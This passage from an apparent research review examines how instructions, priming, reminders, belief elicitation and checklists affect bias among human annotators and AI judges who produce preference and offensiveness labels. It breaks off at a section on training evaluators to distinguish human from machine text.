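In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 crowdworkers in the UK into three groups of 20 and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal opinion. Another decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using a short definition (the post is abusive and targets a protected group or its members). The third group answered the same question with detailed guidelines.

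| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa (version for many annotators) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines had a large effect, and the short definition had no detectable effect. People given the short definition tended to disagree about the same posts as people who gave their own opinion, which suggests that they fell back on their personal views. If this carries over to preference labels, adding a sentence about hedges to a briefing may achieve little. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because in the prompts as printed, only the people given detailed guidelines were also asked to set their own feelings aside.

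The researchers chose posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so there was plenty of disagreement to remove. They measured only agreement and had no independent standard of accuracy. Guidelines that wrongly classified every insult as hate speech might have produced agreement just as high. The experiment shows that detailed guidelines can change labels substantially, but not whether the new labels are better.

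Guidelines usually include examples, and annotators can copy features of an example that its writer never meant to teach. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 language-understanding benchmarks whose test items crowdworkers had written after reading instructions. They identified the most common word pattern among the examples in each set of instructions. On average, this pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of the items crowdworkers wrote. In one benchmark, 36% of the examples and 59% of the collected questions began with "What is the name".

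The match alone doesn't prove copying, since some tasks lead writers to certain phrases anyway. So Parmar and colleagues ran a very small test in which 10 graduate students wrote questions for two of the benchmarks, with and without examples. For a task about the duration of events, 68% of questions followed the "how long" pattern when the instructions contained examples and 38% when they did not. For the "What is the name" task, the figures were 32% and 8%.

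The pattern also affected the models. A smaller language model trained only on items with the dominant pattern scored 55.9 on average, on a scale of 0 to 100, on test items of that kind and 42.2 on the rest. The larger version had a narrower gap, scoring 54.5 and 50.

These annotators were writing questions rather than choosing between two answers, but copying is a plausible risk in both tasks. Annotators may learn to reject hedges if every example in a briefing rejects a hedged answer because it is wrong, or to reward hedges if a corrective briefing contains only good ones. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, perhaps with a different random selection for each annotator. For hedges, that would mean including both correct and incorrect answers, each in hedged and direct wording.

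Developers could also check which rule annotators are applying. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most projects record only the final label, not the guideline behind it, and proposes recording both. Developers could then tell whether an annotator rejected an answer for a factual error or for being unclear. However, annotators might still give a respectable reason for a choice they actually based on tone.

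### Should developers correct their annotators?

Correcting annotators makes sense only if they were supposed to be doing something else. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They might extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to examine. They might provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they might have authority, as members of a representative group entitled to decide how the system should behave.

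OpenAI chose extension, and Ouyang and colleagues stated openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. If that is the goal, an annotator who departs from the researchers' standard has made a mistake, and coaching removes nothing of value. One objection is that a few developers then decide what millions of users get. Coyne accepts that this risks elitism and paternalism, but notes that it also keeps responsibility with the company, which has a legitimate interest in how its product responds. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines make the chosen standard visible, so outsiders can challenge it.

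If annotators have authority, coaching them to agree with the developer defeats the purpose. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over the company that hires and instructs them, just as governments create independent agencies and then accept their decisions. Representation is a more practical difficulty, because on Coyne's account annotators gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public. In a demographic survey that only 19 InstructGPT annotators answered, 75% of respondents were under 35 and about 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi. A company could also screen annotators for agreement and then present the result as the public's decision, shifting responsibility for its own choices.

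When annotators provide evidence, whether a developer should correct them depends on the subject. A developer can reasonably use an atlas to correct an error about capitals, but one who wants to know what a community finds offensive should not coach its members towards the developer's own view, because that destroys the evidence. Instructions often leave annotators' role unclear. Coyne gives the example of OpenAI asking annotators to ensure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which does not settle whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own. He suspects that this ambiguity explains some of the disagreement between annotators.

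All of this assumes that annotators have a view to correct or protect, but *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often do not. In PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. When the same person rated two nearly identical items in PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. The figure was 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests, although the paired requests were less alike.

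The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given an identical exchange clearly different scores. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected preferences people had constructed on the spot. These are proportions of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The classification also depends heavily on the content of the exchange, since the researchers assume that a greeting gives nobody grounds for a preference.

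Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with wording and subject. They also argue that a better statistical model would not solve the problem by treating the inconsistencies as noise, because those in PluriHarms leaned in one direction. More consistent annotators rated requests as more harmful, by about 13 points on average, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

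That is a large change, but it isn't necessarily an improvement. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour harsh annotators over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Repeating a few items is an easy way to find arbitrary labels, but it will not detect a stable bias. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check. An annotator who always rejects hedged responses will pass too.

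Coyne recommends splitting labelling into separate dimensions and deciding the annotators' role in each. For a hedged answer, annotators could first judge whether it is correct, and a developer could check their judgements against a reference work. How often a chatbot should mention its doubts is partly a question of style, which Coyne would largely leave to the developer. A general instruction not to penalise uncertainty does not separate these two questions.

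## Telling annotators about dialect before they rate offensiveness

Annotators may misjudge an item because they lack a fact about it, and a developer can show them that fact beside the item. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tried this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* with tweets in African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans. This is the priming experiment that Zhou and colleagues cite.

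### The pattern in the labels and the classifiers

In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled for hate speech and milder abuse. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a word-based detector from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), which draws on the locations of 60 million tweets and census data about race. The more a tweet resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely workers were to have labelled it "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

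The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that workers had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection marked 46% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9% of those in "white-aligned" English, the detector's category for wording associated with white users. The gap was narrower on tweets from people who had stated their own race, where the classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 20% for African American users and 13.5% for white users.

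These gaps are bias only if AAE tweets are no more offensive on average than other tweets. Sap and colleagues say that they assume this, and that checking it would take a deep understanding of social norms about swearing.

### What the workers saw

For the priming experiment, the researchers had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rate 1,351 tweets from the two collections. They gathered five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions, with different workers in each. Workers answered yes, maybe or no to two questions: whether the tweet seemed offensive or disrespectful "to you", and whether it could be considered so "to anyone".

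In the control condition, workers saw the tweet after the words "A Twitter user tweeted". The dialect condition added, "which our AI system thinks is in African American English." The race condition described the author as "a Twitter user that is likely Black/African American", which was inferred from the dialect. Workers in both primed conditions could tick a box if the AI's prediction seemed wrong.

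The primed workers also received extra instructions stating that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and that a reclaimed slur and the suffix "-ass" "are considered harmless in African American English". The race version made the same claim about Black speakers and included worked examples. These labeled both posts attributed to Black authors "not toxic" and most of those attributed to white authors "toxic".

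The priming therefore combined a fact about each tweet with a rule for using it, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### The ratings

Sap and colleagues report these results for AAE tweets:

| Condition | Workers | Offensive to you: yes | Maybe | Offensive to anyone: yes | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 110 | 26.9% | 12.5% | 42.5% | 25.1% |
| Dialect | 143 | 23.2% | 12.8% | 33.1% | 22.7% |
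| Race | 81 | 18.0% | 15.0% | 30.1% | 28.4% |

They scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, then compared the averages with t-tests. The average for offence to anyone was 0.55 in the control condition and 0.44 in both primed conditions, and both differences were significant (p well below 0.001). The average for offence to the worker was significantly lower than the control only in the race condition, where it fell from 0.33 to 0.25.

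Workers gave about 50 to 80 ratings each on average, so treating all the ratings as independent overstates the statistical certainty of the results. The paper mentions no correction for this, but the main result would probably hold with one. If we count each worker once and assume that workers' personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, the drop from 0.55 to 0.44 is still about four standard errors, and the drop in personal offence is between two and three standard errors. The researchers do not explain how they assigned workers to conditions, although the share of white workers was similar in all three (72% to 77%).

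So workers gave the same tweets different labels when they had more information about them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text, and the result supports that limited claim.

### Did the workers judge better?

The sample included tweets in other dialects, but Sap and colleagues report the effect of priming only for AAE, so readers cannot tell whether primed workers became more lenient towards tweets in every dialect. The researchers also had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive, so the results don't show whether priming helped workers identify offensive tweets more accurately or only changed how readily they called a tweet offensive.

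The reported fall from 42.5% to 30.1% in AAE tweets flagged as offensive could mean that priming made workers better at telling insults from harmless remarks, or only that they flagged fewer of both. Suppose that 100 AAE tweets include 20 real insults and 80 harmless remarks, and that unprimed workers flag 16 of the insults and 27 of the harmless remarks. After priming, they flag 30 tweets in total. If these are 16 insults and 14 harmless remarks, the workers have become better at telling the two apart. If they are 13 insults and 17 harmless remarks, the workers miss three more insults and tell the two apart no better than before (d′ is about 1.3 before priming and 1.2 after).

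Setting a standard would have been hard, partly because the original labels served a different purpose. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) note in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* that the smaller collection's definition of "offensive" covers any text with profanity, harmful or not. A worker who flags "I saw his ass yesterday" has applied that definition correctly. A developer who wants to find hostile tweets instead needs to change the definition, whatever the annotators know about dialect.

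To test how much the swear words matter, Harris and colleagues also trained newer classifiers on the same two collections and replaced the swear words in roughly 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning. This reduced the share classified as hateful, abusive or offensive by roughly 20 to 30%, whereas the AAE grammar they examined made little difference. The priming instructions therefore addressed a feature that affects labels, at least those assigned by classifiers.

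Workers might also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, even if their own opinions hadn't changed. Psychologists call this a demand effect. The instructions made the wanted answers fairly obvious by telling workers that certain words were harmless. The printed instructions also warned that workers whose answers were "very different from what we're looking for" might face a limit on further tasks. Sap and colleagues caution that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the answers.

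Answers to the two questions are only weak evidence about this. In the dialect condition, workers' ratings of what might offend others changed more than their ratings of their own reaction, as one would expect if they had learned something about how other people use the words. In the race condition, workers also reported less personal offence. They may have sincerely reconsidered, or they may have been reluctant to call a Black person's ordinary speech offensive. The drop in offence "to anyone" is odd if the question is taken literally, because a word that AAE speakers find harmless could still offend someone else.

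The researchers also did not train a classifier on the primed labels. They showed that classifiers reproduce the bias in existing labels, which makes it plausible that better labels would help. As further support, Harris and colleagues cite *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), which found that correcting the training data reduced this bias more than common debiasing techniques did. But if priming makes annotators miss real insults in AAE, a classifier trained on their labels could learn to miss them too. Harris and colleagues point out that some of these insults target Black people who belong to another marginalised group.

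### What annotators believe

Dialect priming is based on the assumption that annotators misjudge AAE because they do not recognise it or do not know how its speakers use certain words. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues studied the role of beliefs by asking 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, five of them in AAE without swear words, and to answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and AAE posts as very slightly more racist (0.09).

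In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and some of the AAE posts contained swear words. More conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. These are correlations, so they do not show that conservative beliefs caused the ratings. But if some annotators rate AAE as more offensive because they are hostile to its speakers, telling them the dialect may do little to change their ratings.

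Contrary to the researchers' expectations, white and Black annotators did not differ measurably in how offensive they found AAE posts. If unfamiliarity with the dialect were the main cause of high ratings, Black annotators would probably give lower ones. The first study was a weak test of this, though, because it had only about 80 Black participants and its AAE posts lacked the swear words that the 2019 instructions explained. The 2021 paper suggests priming annotators or recruiting ones who speak or understand AAE, but tests neither. Workers in the 2019 experiment could report their race and political leaning, but the paper does not break down the effect of priming by either.

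Lower ratings are also not necessarily closer to Black readers' views. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than every other racial group did. The study did not test priming, but its finding is a reason not to assume that lower offensiveness ratings are better.

### Objections to inferring race from dialect

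*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, the source of the detector, cautions that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American. The detector's estimates for individual tweets correlated only weakly with authors' self-reported race (0.21), so the statement that an author was "likely Black" must often have had weak evidence behind it. In *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021) object more generally to treating race as a fixed label with a correct value. They add that the tweet dataset behind the detector was "explicitly not intended to infer race".

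Sap and colleagues acknowledge that dialect is only a proxy for race, but their finding about classifiers does not depend on that proxy, because a gap also appeared between authors who had stated their race. A developer who primes annotators can avoid much of the problem by naming the dialect and leaving out the author's race. The dialect condition lowered ratings of offence to anyone as much as the race condition did, but its instructions also told workers that dialect is strongly associated with race, so the experiment did not test the effect of telling workers about dialect alone.

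*Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) criticizes research on AAE and toxicity more broadly, including the 2019 paper. It credits that paper with explaining why the bias is harmful: for instance, platforms may remove AAE speakers' posts or push them to change how they write. But it argues that the dialect cannot be separated from its speakers, who face racism, or from the long-standing view of AAE as bad English. This matters for priming because an annotator who holds that view may judge a tweet more harshly after seeing its dialect named.

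In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) used language models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 to label seven hate-speech datasets. Adding dialect information to the prompts made the models more likely to put tweets in African American English into categories such as hateful or offensive, the opposite of what Sap and colleagues found with people. This does not refute the human result, since models may respond differently, but developers cannot assume that dialect priming will affect AI judges the same way. Later researchers have mostly cited the human experiment rather than repeated it.

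A repeat could borrow the design of *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026). Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in both standard English and AAE, with the same content, and asked 19 language models whether each was toxic. Eighteen labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was about 9 percentage points. Because the content is identical, a gap between the versions is hard to defend, even when people disagree about how toxic the message is. Researchers could test whether priming closes the gap for human annotators. They would also need to include clear insults in both dialects, since the gap would also close if annotators stopped flagging anything.

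### What the equivalent would be for a hedged answer

The experiment gave workers information about the tweet and about what certain words mean to the people who use them. It did not ask workers to reflect on their own prejudices, so it is poor evidence for the remedy Zhou and colleagues describe, which is to make annotators aware of a bias against uncertainty.

To work like dialect priming, a note about a hedged answer would have to give annotators evidence of whether the model had reason to be unsure. "This answer contains a hedge" only tells them what they can already see. A more useful note would tell them, for example, that the model named Nouakchott as the capital of Mauritania in only 11 of 20 attempts. Annotators could then see that "I think it's Nouakchott" reflects the model's inconsistency better than a plain statement does. If the model had given the same answer all 20 times,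 the hedge would look less justified, although a model can also be consistently wrong.

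## Reminding annotators of their opinions, or asking what others would say

Sap and colleagues gave the workers who rated tweets information about the text, but an annotator can know everything relevant about a text and still label it to suit an opinion. For example, someone who opposes abortion may accept loaded wording in an anti-abortion sentence as neutral but object to equally loaded wording from the other side. Researchers have tried two short instructions to reduce this bias. Awareness reminders draw annotators' attention to their own opinions, and social projection asks annotators how they think most other people would label the item.

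### Measuring the pull of an opinion

In a short 2018 paper, *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju describe a way to measure this kind of bias. They use ten controversial topics, including abortion, capital punishment and feminism. Each topic has a main statement, such as "Abortion should be legal", and four opinionated statements from Wikipedia or ideological books, two on each side. Workers first read guidelines with examples, then label the statements as "biased", "neutral" or "I don't know". Afterwards they rate their agreement with each main statement on a five-point scale.

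The researchers expected workers to label a statement as neutral more often when they agreed with it. For example, a worker who wants abortion to be illegal might see a sentence that calls it murder as neutral. This would be an error by the study's standard, because the guidelines told workers to judge the wording, not the position.

The 2018 paper proposes comparing workers' opinions with their labels but gives no formula. In its simplest form, the calculation could be

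$$\text{worker bias} = P(\text{labels "biased"} \mid \text{disagrees}) - P(\text{labels "biased"} \mid \text{agrees})$$

Suppose a worker labels 70% of the statements they disagree with as biased, and 30% of those they agree with. Their score is 40 points. If all workers have this score and half are on each side of a topic, every statement gets a 50–50 split, so the labels are useless but don't favour either side. If 80% of the workers support legal abortion, 38% of all workers will label a typical statement supporting it as biased, and 62% will label a typical statement opposing it as biased. A majority vote then records the first statement as neutral and the second as biased, even if they are equally slanted.

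Having two statements on each side of every topic makes this score fairly robust to a criterion shift. If a reminder makes the worker 20 percentage points more likely to call any statement biased, the rates become 90% and 50%, and the score stays at 40. People do differ in how readily they call statements biased. Hube and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yano and co-authors in which conservative crowdworkers saw more bias than moderates did in both liberal and conservative statements. That difference alone would not show up as a preference for either side.

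A worker who labels every statement neutral, or clicks at random, also scores about zero, so a low score does not make someone a good annotator. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy too, but accuracy can mislead with these materials. All four statements on each topic are opinionated. If the guidelines count most of them as biased, a reminder that makes workers quicker to call statements biased will raise accuracy without making workers better at telling biased statements from neutral ones.

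### What is known about the reminders

The full study by Hube and colleagues, *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019), found that, as expected, workers were more likely to call a statement neutral if it matched their own view. *Investigating and Mitigating Biases in Crowdsourced Data* (2021), by Hettiachchi, Sanderson and colleagues, summarises the result as showing that strong opinions led to biased labels even among experienced workers. Hiring experienced workers therefore does not remove the need to address the bias.

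Evidence that either instruction reduces the bias is weaker. *Demographic Biases of Crowd Workers in Key Opinion Leaders Finding* (2021) calls the 2019 study's approach to mitigation promising and says it could improve data quality, but gives no figures. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima later tried both instructions on language models in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). They found that social projection did little and described this as inconsistent with the results for humans, which suggests that it helped crowdworkers somewhat. Neither remark establishes how much the bias fell, whether the change was statistically significant, or whether the labels became more accurate. Both instructions may plausibly help, but it would be rash to rely on either in a labelling project.

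A reminder doesn't change the question, so it relies on annotators to notice when their opinion is affecting the answer. This is hard because people tend to be poor at seeing bias in themselves. With social projection, annotators instead answer a question about what others would say, which they can do without any insight into their own opinions.

A reminder can also be personalised. If a worker has said that abortion should be legal, the developer can show that answer beside each statement on the topic and ask the worker to set it aside. Unlike a general warning, this doesn't require workers to work out for themselves which opinion might interfere. But the developer has to ask for opinions before the labelling, whereas the 2018 design asked afterwards. Asking first shows workers what the researchers are looking for. Some may then label their own side's statements as biased to appear fair,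 which would be a demand effect.

Besides awareness, Hube and colleagues had suggested balancing the labels of workers who hold different opinions and giving less weight to strongly biased workers. Neither remedy requires anyone to change their mind. Balancing would deal with the lopsided crowd in the abortion example, provided that workers report their opinions honestly. It cannot help with a bias that nearly everyone shares, because there may be too few workers with the opposite opinion.

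### Asking Democrats and Republicans about other people

*Reducing Annotator Bias by Belief Elicitation* (2024), by Jakobsen and colleagues, develops the idea behind social projection through belief elicitation, which means asking annotators what they believe other annotators would answer. In two survey experiments, a total of 1,590 Democrats and Republicans in the United States judged whether statements were arguments, then reported their beliefs about other people's judgements.

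The researchers defined bias as a systematic difference between Democrats and Republicans. In both experiments, belief elicitation reduced bias in this sense, as the two groups differed less in what they thought others would say than in their own judgements.

Asking annotators what others would say might work partly because people know something about those who disagree with them. A Democrat may see a convincing argument in a sentence about gun control and still realise that many Republicans would see only an assertion. Asking only for the annotator's own judgement leaves that knowledge unused. What others would say is also a factual question, so researchers can check the answers by collecting enough judgements.

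To see how the gap narrows, suppose that 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans would call a statement an argument, and that the two groups are equally large. The true overall share is 55%, and the gap in judgements is 30 points. Suppose also that each side knows its own views but overestimates how much the other side agrees with it. Democrats guess that 55% of Republicans would say yes, which gives an overall estimate of 62.5%. Republicans guess 55% for Democrats, which gives 47.5%. The gap has halved to 15 points, even though each side misjudged the other by 15 points.

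Belief elicitation also requires relatively few labels. Jakobsen and colleagues point out that averaging everyone's labels tends to erase the views of minority groups, and that the usual alternative, modelling each annotator separately, requires many labels from each person. One person's estimate of what others think contains some information about many people, so the method needs neither a large group for each item nor many labels from each annotator.

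However, a smaller gap between parties does not mean that the answers are more accurate, because both parties could converge on the wrong answer. Whether a sentence is an argument also depends partly on how "argument" is defined. The definition of bias excludes errors that Democrats and Republicans share. A dislike of hedged answers is probably one such error, since there is no obvious reason for it to differ by party.

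### When annotators misjudge other people, or the majority is wrong

Annotators can only correct for their own views if they have a reasonable idea of other people's. In the belief elicitation study, participants sometimes misjudged Republicans and adjusted too far as a result. The same invented figures show how this can happen. If Democrats assume that only 10% of Republicans would call the statement an argument, their overall estimate drops to 40%, while Republicans who guess correctly say 55%. The Democrats' own judgements were higher than the Republicans', so the intervention has reversed the bias instead of removing it.

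Americans can guess what each political party thinks relatively easily, because they hear a good deal about it. Annotators have much less information for guessing how strangers feel about a chatbot that says "I think it's Nouakchott". They may assume that others share their taste, in which case asking what others would say will produce the same answers as asking annotators for their own opinions.

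A more serious problem arises when annotators predict the majority correctly and the majority is wrong. Take the two replies about Rome and New York, where 55% of annotators prefer the wrong one. If the developer asks everyone which reply most people would choose, and everyone guesses correctly, all the labels will favour the wrong reply. Annotators who know the geography will have followed the instructions and set their knowledge aside. The original labels implied a reward gap of 0.20 in favour of the wrong reply, but under the Bradley-Terry formula unanimous labels imply an infinite one.

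Asking for a percentage keeps the error from growing, though it doesn't remove it. If annotators estimate that 55% of people would choose the wrong reply, the developer can use 55% as the label, and the gap stays at 0.20. The usual form of social projection asks each worker for the label the majority would pick, which discards the size of the majority.

Social projection would probably strengthen the existing preference against hedged texts, which lose slightly more often than they win in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined. An annotator who values "I'm not sure" might expect most people to find it unhelpful, and would then label against their own better judgement. Social projection makes most sense when the developer wants to know what a community thinks and the annotators are an unrepresentative sample of it. Even then, it could work against the minorities Jakobsen and colleagues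 were concerned about, since their members would be asked to report the majority's view instead of their own.

### Looking for biases before the labelling starts

A reminder has to name a bias, so somebody must first work out which biases a task is likely to cause. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) offers 12 questions for this, adapted from a list that Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors wrote for business decisions. The task's designers answer the questions, ideally before collecting any data, so annotators don't have to identify their own biases.

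In the running example, workers judge whether products are relevant to a search for "paella pan". A worker who likes a certain brand might mark its products as relevant (the affect heuristic). One who has just seen several unrelated items might accept an ordinary saucepan because it looks close by comparison (anchoring). Others might favour products with titles in capital letters (salience), or overestimate how well they can tell a paella pan from a wok (overconfidence). A few questions are about pay and working conditions, such as whether workers know how long the task will take. These conditions affect who finishes the task more than how workers judge each item.

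None of the 12 questions is about uncertain wording, but two are close. One is whether irrelevant information could influence the judgement (the halo effect), and the other is whether workers could be swayed by how much they like an item. A developer who took these seriously would at least consider whether annotators might mistake a pleasantly confident tone for accuracy.

The checklist also casts doubt on social projection. Its third question is whether the design gives workers "some notion of other people's evaluation", because workers may follow the crowd. Social projection tells them to answer as the crowd would, though it doesn't show them anyone else's ratings.

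Draws and colleagues suggest that designers who find a possible bias measure it, change the task to reduce it, or document it as a limitation of the data. To measure the affect heuristic, for example, they would ask workers how much they like each product and test whether liking predicts relevance ratings. They advise choosing a specific criterion for whether a bias is present, since they know of no standard tests. The same approach could work for hedges if annotators rated how much they liked a reply's tone, separately from whether it was correct.

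They also reviewed studies from three years of a leading crowdsourcing conference and found that cognitive biases could have affected the vast majority, but that researchers rarely assessed or reported these biases. This is a good argument for using some checklist, but showing that this one leads to better labels would take a comparison between tasks designed with it and without it.

### Turning the two instructions into prompts

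Developers increasingly use AI judges, and can give them much the same instructions as human annotators. Sumita and colleagues added each instruction to prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the reminder, they used one sentence asking the model to answer "while being aware of order bias", or whichever bias they were testing. For social projection, they asked the model for the answer most people would give.

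They used a benchmark called CoBBLEr, with 50 questions and answers from 16 language models. The judge compared every pair of answers to each question twice, with one irrelevant feature changed in between, making 12,000 comparisons per bias. To test the bandwagon effect, for example, they told the judge the first time that 80% of people preferred one answer, and the second time that 80% preferred the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge sided with the supposed majority both times. A judge that ignores the claim scores 0, and one that chooses at random scores 0.25.

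GPT-3.5 followed the invented majority 52.4% of the time with the ordinary prompt. Asking it to give a reason for its choice reduced this to 36.8%, but the social projection instruction raised it to 95.5%.

If a prompt states that 80% of people prefer an answer and then asks what most people would say, that answer is the obvious one, so it would be slightly unfair to call this a failure of reasoning by the model. The result clearly illustrates the danger with human annotators. Social projection makes their judgements depend on what they believe the majority thinks, so the labels are only as good as those beliefs.

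The instruction had a mixed effect on GPT-3.5's other scores. Egocentric bias, a preference for whichever answer the prompt described as the judge's own, fell from 0.076 to 0.014, but the preference for longer answers stayed at 0.096. Sumita and colleagues concluded that social projection had little effect overall, while awareness reminders reduced the biases.

These scores measure whether an irrelevant feature sways the judge, but they include no standard for which answer is better. A judge that always picked the first answer listed would get a perfect score for egocentric bias. A reminder that lowers the scores therefore makes the judge less easily swayed in one respect, but may not improve its choices.

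Warnings work better against some biases than others. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave debiasing instructions to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The instructions helped most with the tendency to pick the first option in a list, raising a measure of independence from position by 40.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 5.9 points on questions about social stereotypes but fell by 4.4 points on judgement problems such as anchoring and neglect of base rates.

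There are two reasons to be cautious about the large gain. Huang and colleagues calculated these effects as the difference between a "neutral" and a "biased" condition, so they may not equal the improvement over an ordinary prompt. Also, a model gets the top score on their measure of independence if it picks the first option half the time, but chance on these questions was 36.8%. A model that chose the first option at that rate would score only 0.74 out of 1.

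Still, the contrast between the two kinds of bias makes sense. Someone who learns that the order of the options is arbitrary knows to ignore it, but learning that an initial figure may have distorted their estimate doesn't tell them how far to correct it. If the same contrast holds for people, reminders should work better against a preference for the left-hand reply than against a mistaken belief about Rome.

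### Warning AI judges about confidence

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three AI judges a warning much like the one Zhou and colleagues had in mind for people. They tested the judges on 500 items for each of seven biases. To test for a preference for confident wording, they took questions about common misconceptions and had another language model rewrite the answers so that the wrong one sounded certain and the correct one tentative.

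The standard prompt already told the judges to focus on factual correctness and avoid bias in general. The warning named and explained a specific bias. For confidence bias, it stated that a tentative answer may still be correct and that the judge should not penalise it "for expressing doubt".

The table gives the share of correct choices for three of the biases, first with the standard prompt and then with the warning.

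| Judge | Confident wording | Invented citations | Polished formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% → 99.0% | 78.8% → 90.6% | 97.6% → 96.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% → 96.0% | 71.2% → 82.8% | 95.2% → 94.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 92.8% → 96.4% | 51.0% → 74.8% | 91.2% → 90.8% |

The warning about confidence roughly halved the errors of two judges, from 38 to 20 out of 500 for gpt-oss-120b and from 36 to 18 for Gemma. Claude had made only five errors without it, and its score didn't change. The warning about invented citations helped far more, probably because there were more errors to correct.

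The gains from warnings were less consistent than Yin and colleagues suggest. Across all 21 combinations of judge and bias, the warning raised 13 scores, lowered seven and left one unchanged. The warning about formatting lowered every judge's score, and the one about long answers lowered two out of three. All seven drops were small. The largest was 1.8 points, when Claude became less consistent after a warning that the order of the answers carried no information. The researchers report no significance tests, and a difference of one to nine items out of 500 could easily be chance. Still, the results give no reason to expect that naming a bias will always help.

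They also had each judge criticise its first decision for signs of bias and then decide again. This improved 20 of the 21 scores, although the warning did better on invented citations. Claude initially got 106 of those items wrong. The warning corrected 62 of them but must also have introduced three new errors, since Claude still made 47 in total. Self-criticism corrected only 28. In a typical failure, Claude identified the citation as worthless and the claim as false, but still judged its original choice reasonable because the answer was more relevant to the question.

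The main weakness of the confidence test is that the confident reply is always wrong. A judge could get a perfect score by always choosing the tentative one, without knowing the facts. Suppose a judge knows the answer to 90% of the questions and chooses the confident reply for the rest. It scores 90%. If a warning makes it choose the tentative reply whenever it doesn't know, it scores 100%. On a test where the confident reply was right half the time, it would score 95% both with and without the warning. The halved errors could therefore reflect better attention to the facts, a new preference for doubt, or both.

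The materials may not have isolated hedging either. In the paper's printed example, the confident answer calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death. The correct answer, that nothing in particular happens to them, is labelled "hedged" but expresses no doubt. If many items were like this, the test partly measured whether judges distrust exaggerated certainty, rather than whether they penalise "I'm not sure".

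These preliminary results are directly relevant to developers who use AI judges to produce preference labels, but they are a weak guide for those who employ people. Yin and colleagues suspect that warnings work because the judges already have the knowledge needed to decide correctly but do not apply it by default. That explanation fits judges that were right more than 90% of the time before any warning about confidence, but it fits human annotators less well, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed many factual errors.

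The same words can also affect people and models differently. Social projection did little for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though it seemed to help crowdworkers. Information about dialect made people more lenient towards tweets in African American English but made language models harsher. An AI judge also processes the full warning with every pair of replies, while a person probably stops reading it after seeing it many times.

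## Training evaluators to tell human from machine text

Unlike a reminder to judge differently, training gives annotators practice at doing so. It requires questions with known answers, such as whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested three short forms of training on this question in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. Zhou and colleagues cite that study when they suggest training annotators to notice a bias against uncertainty.

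### What untrained evaluators could do

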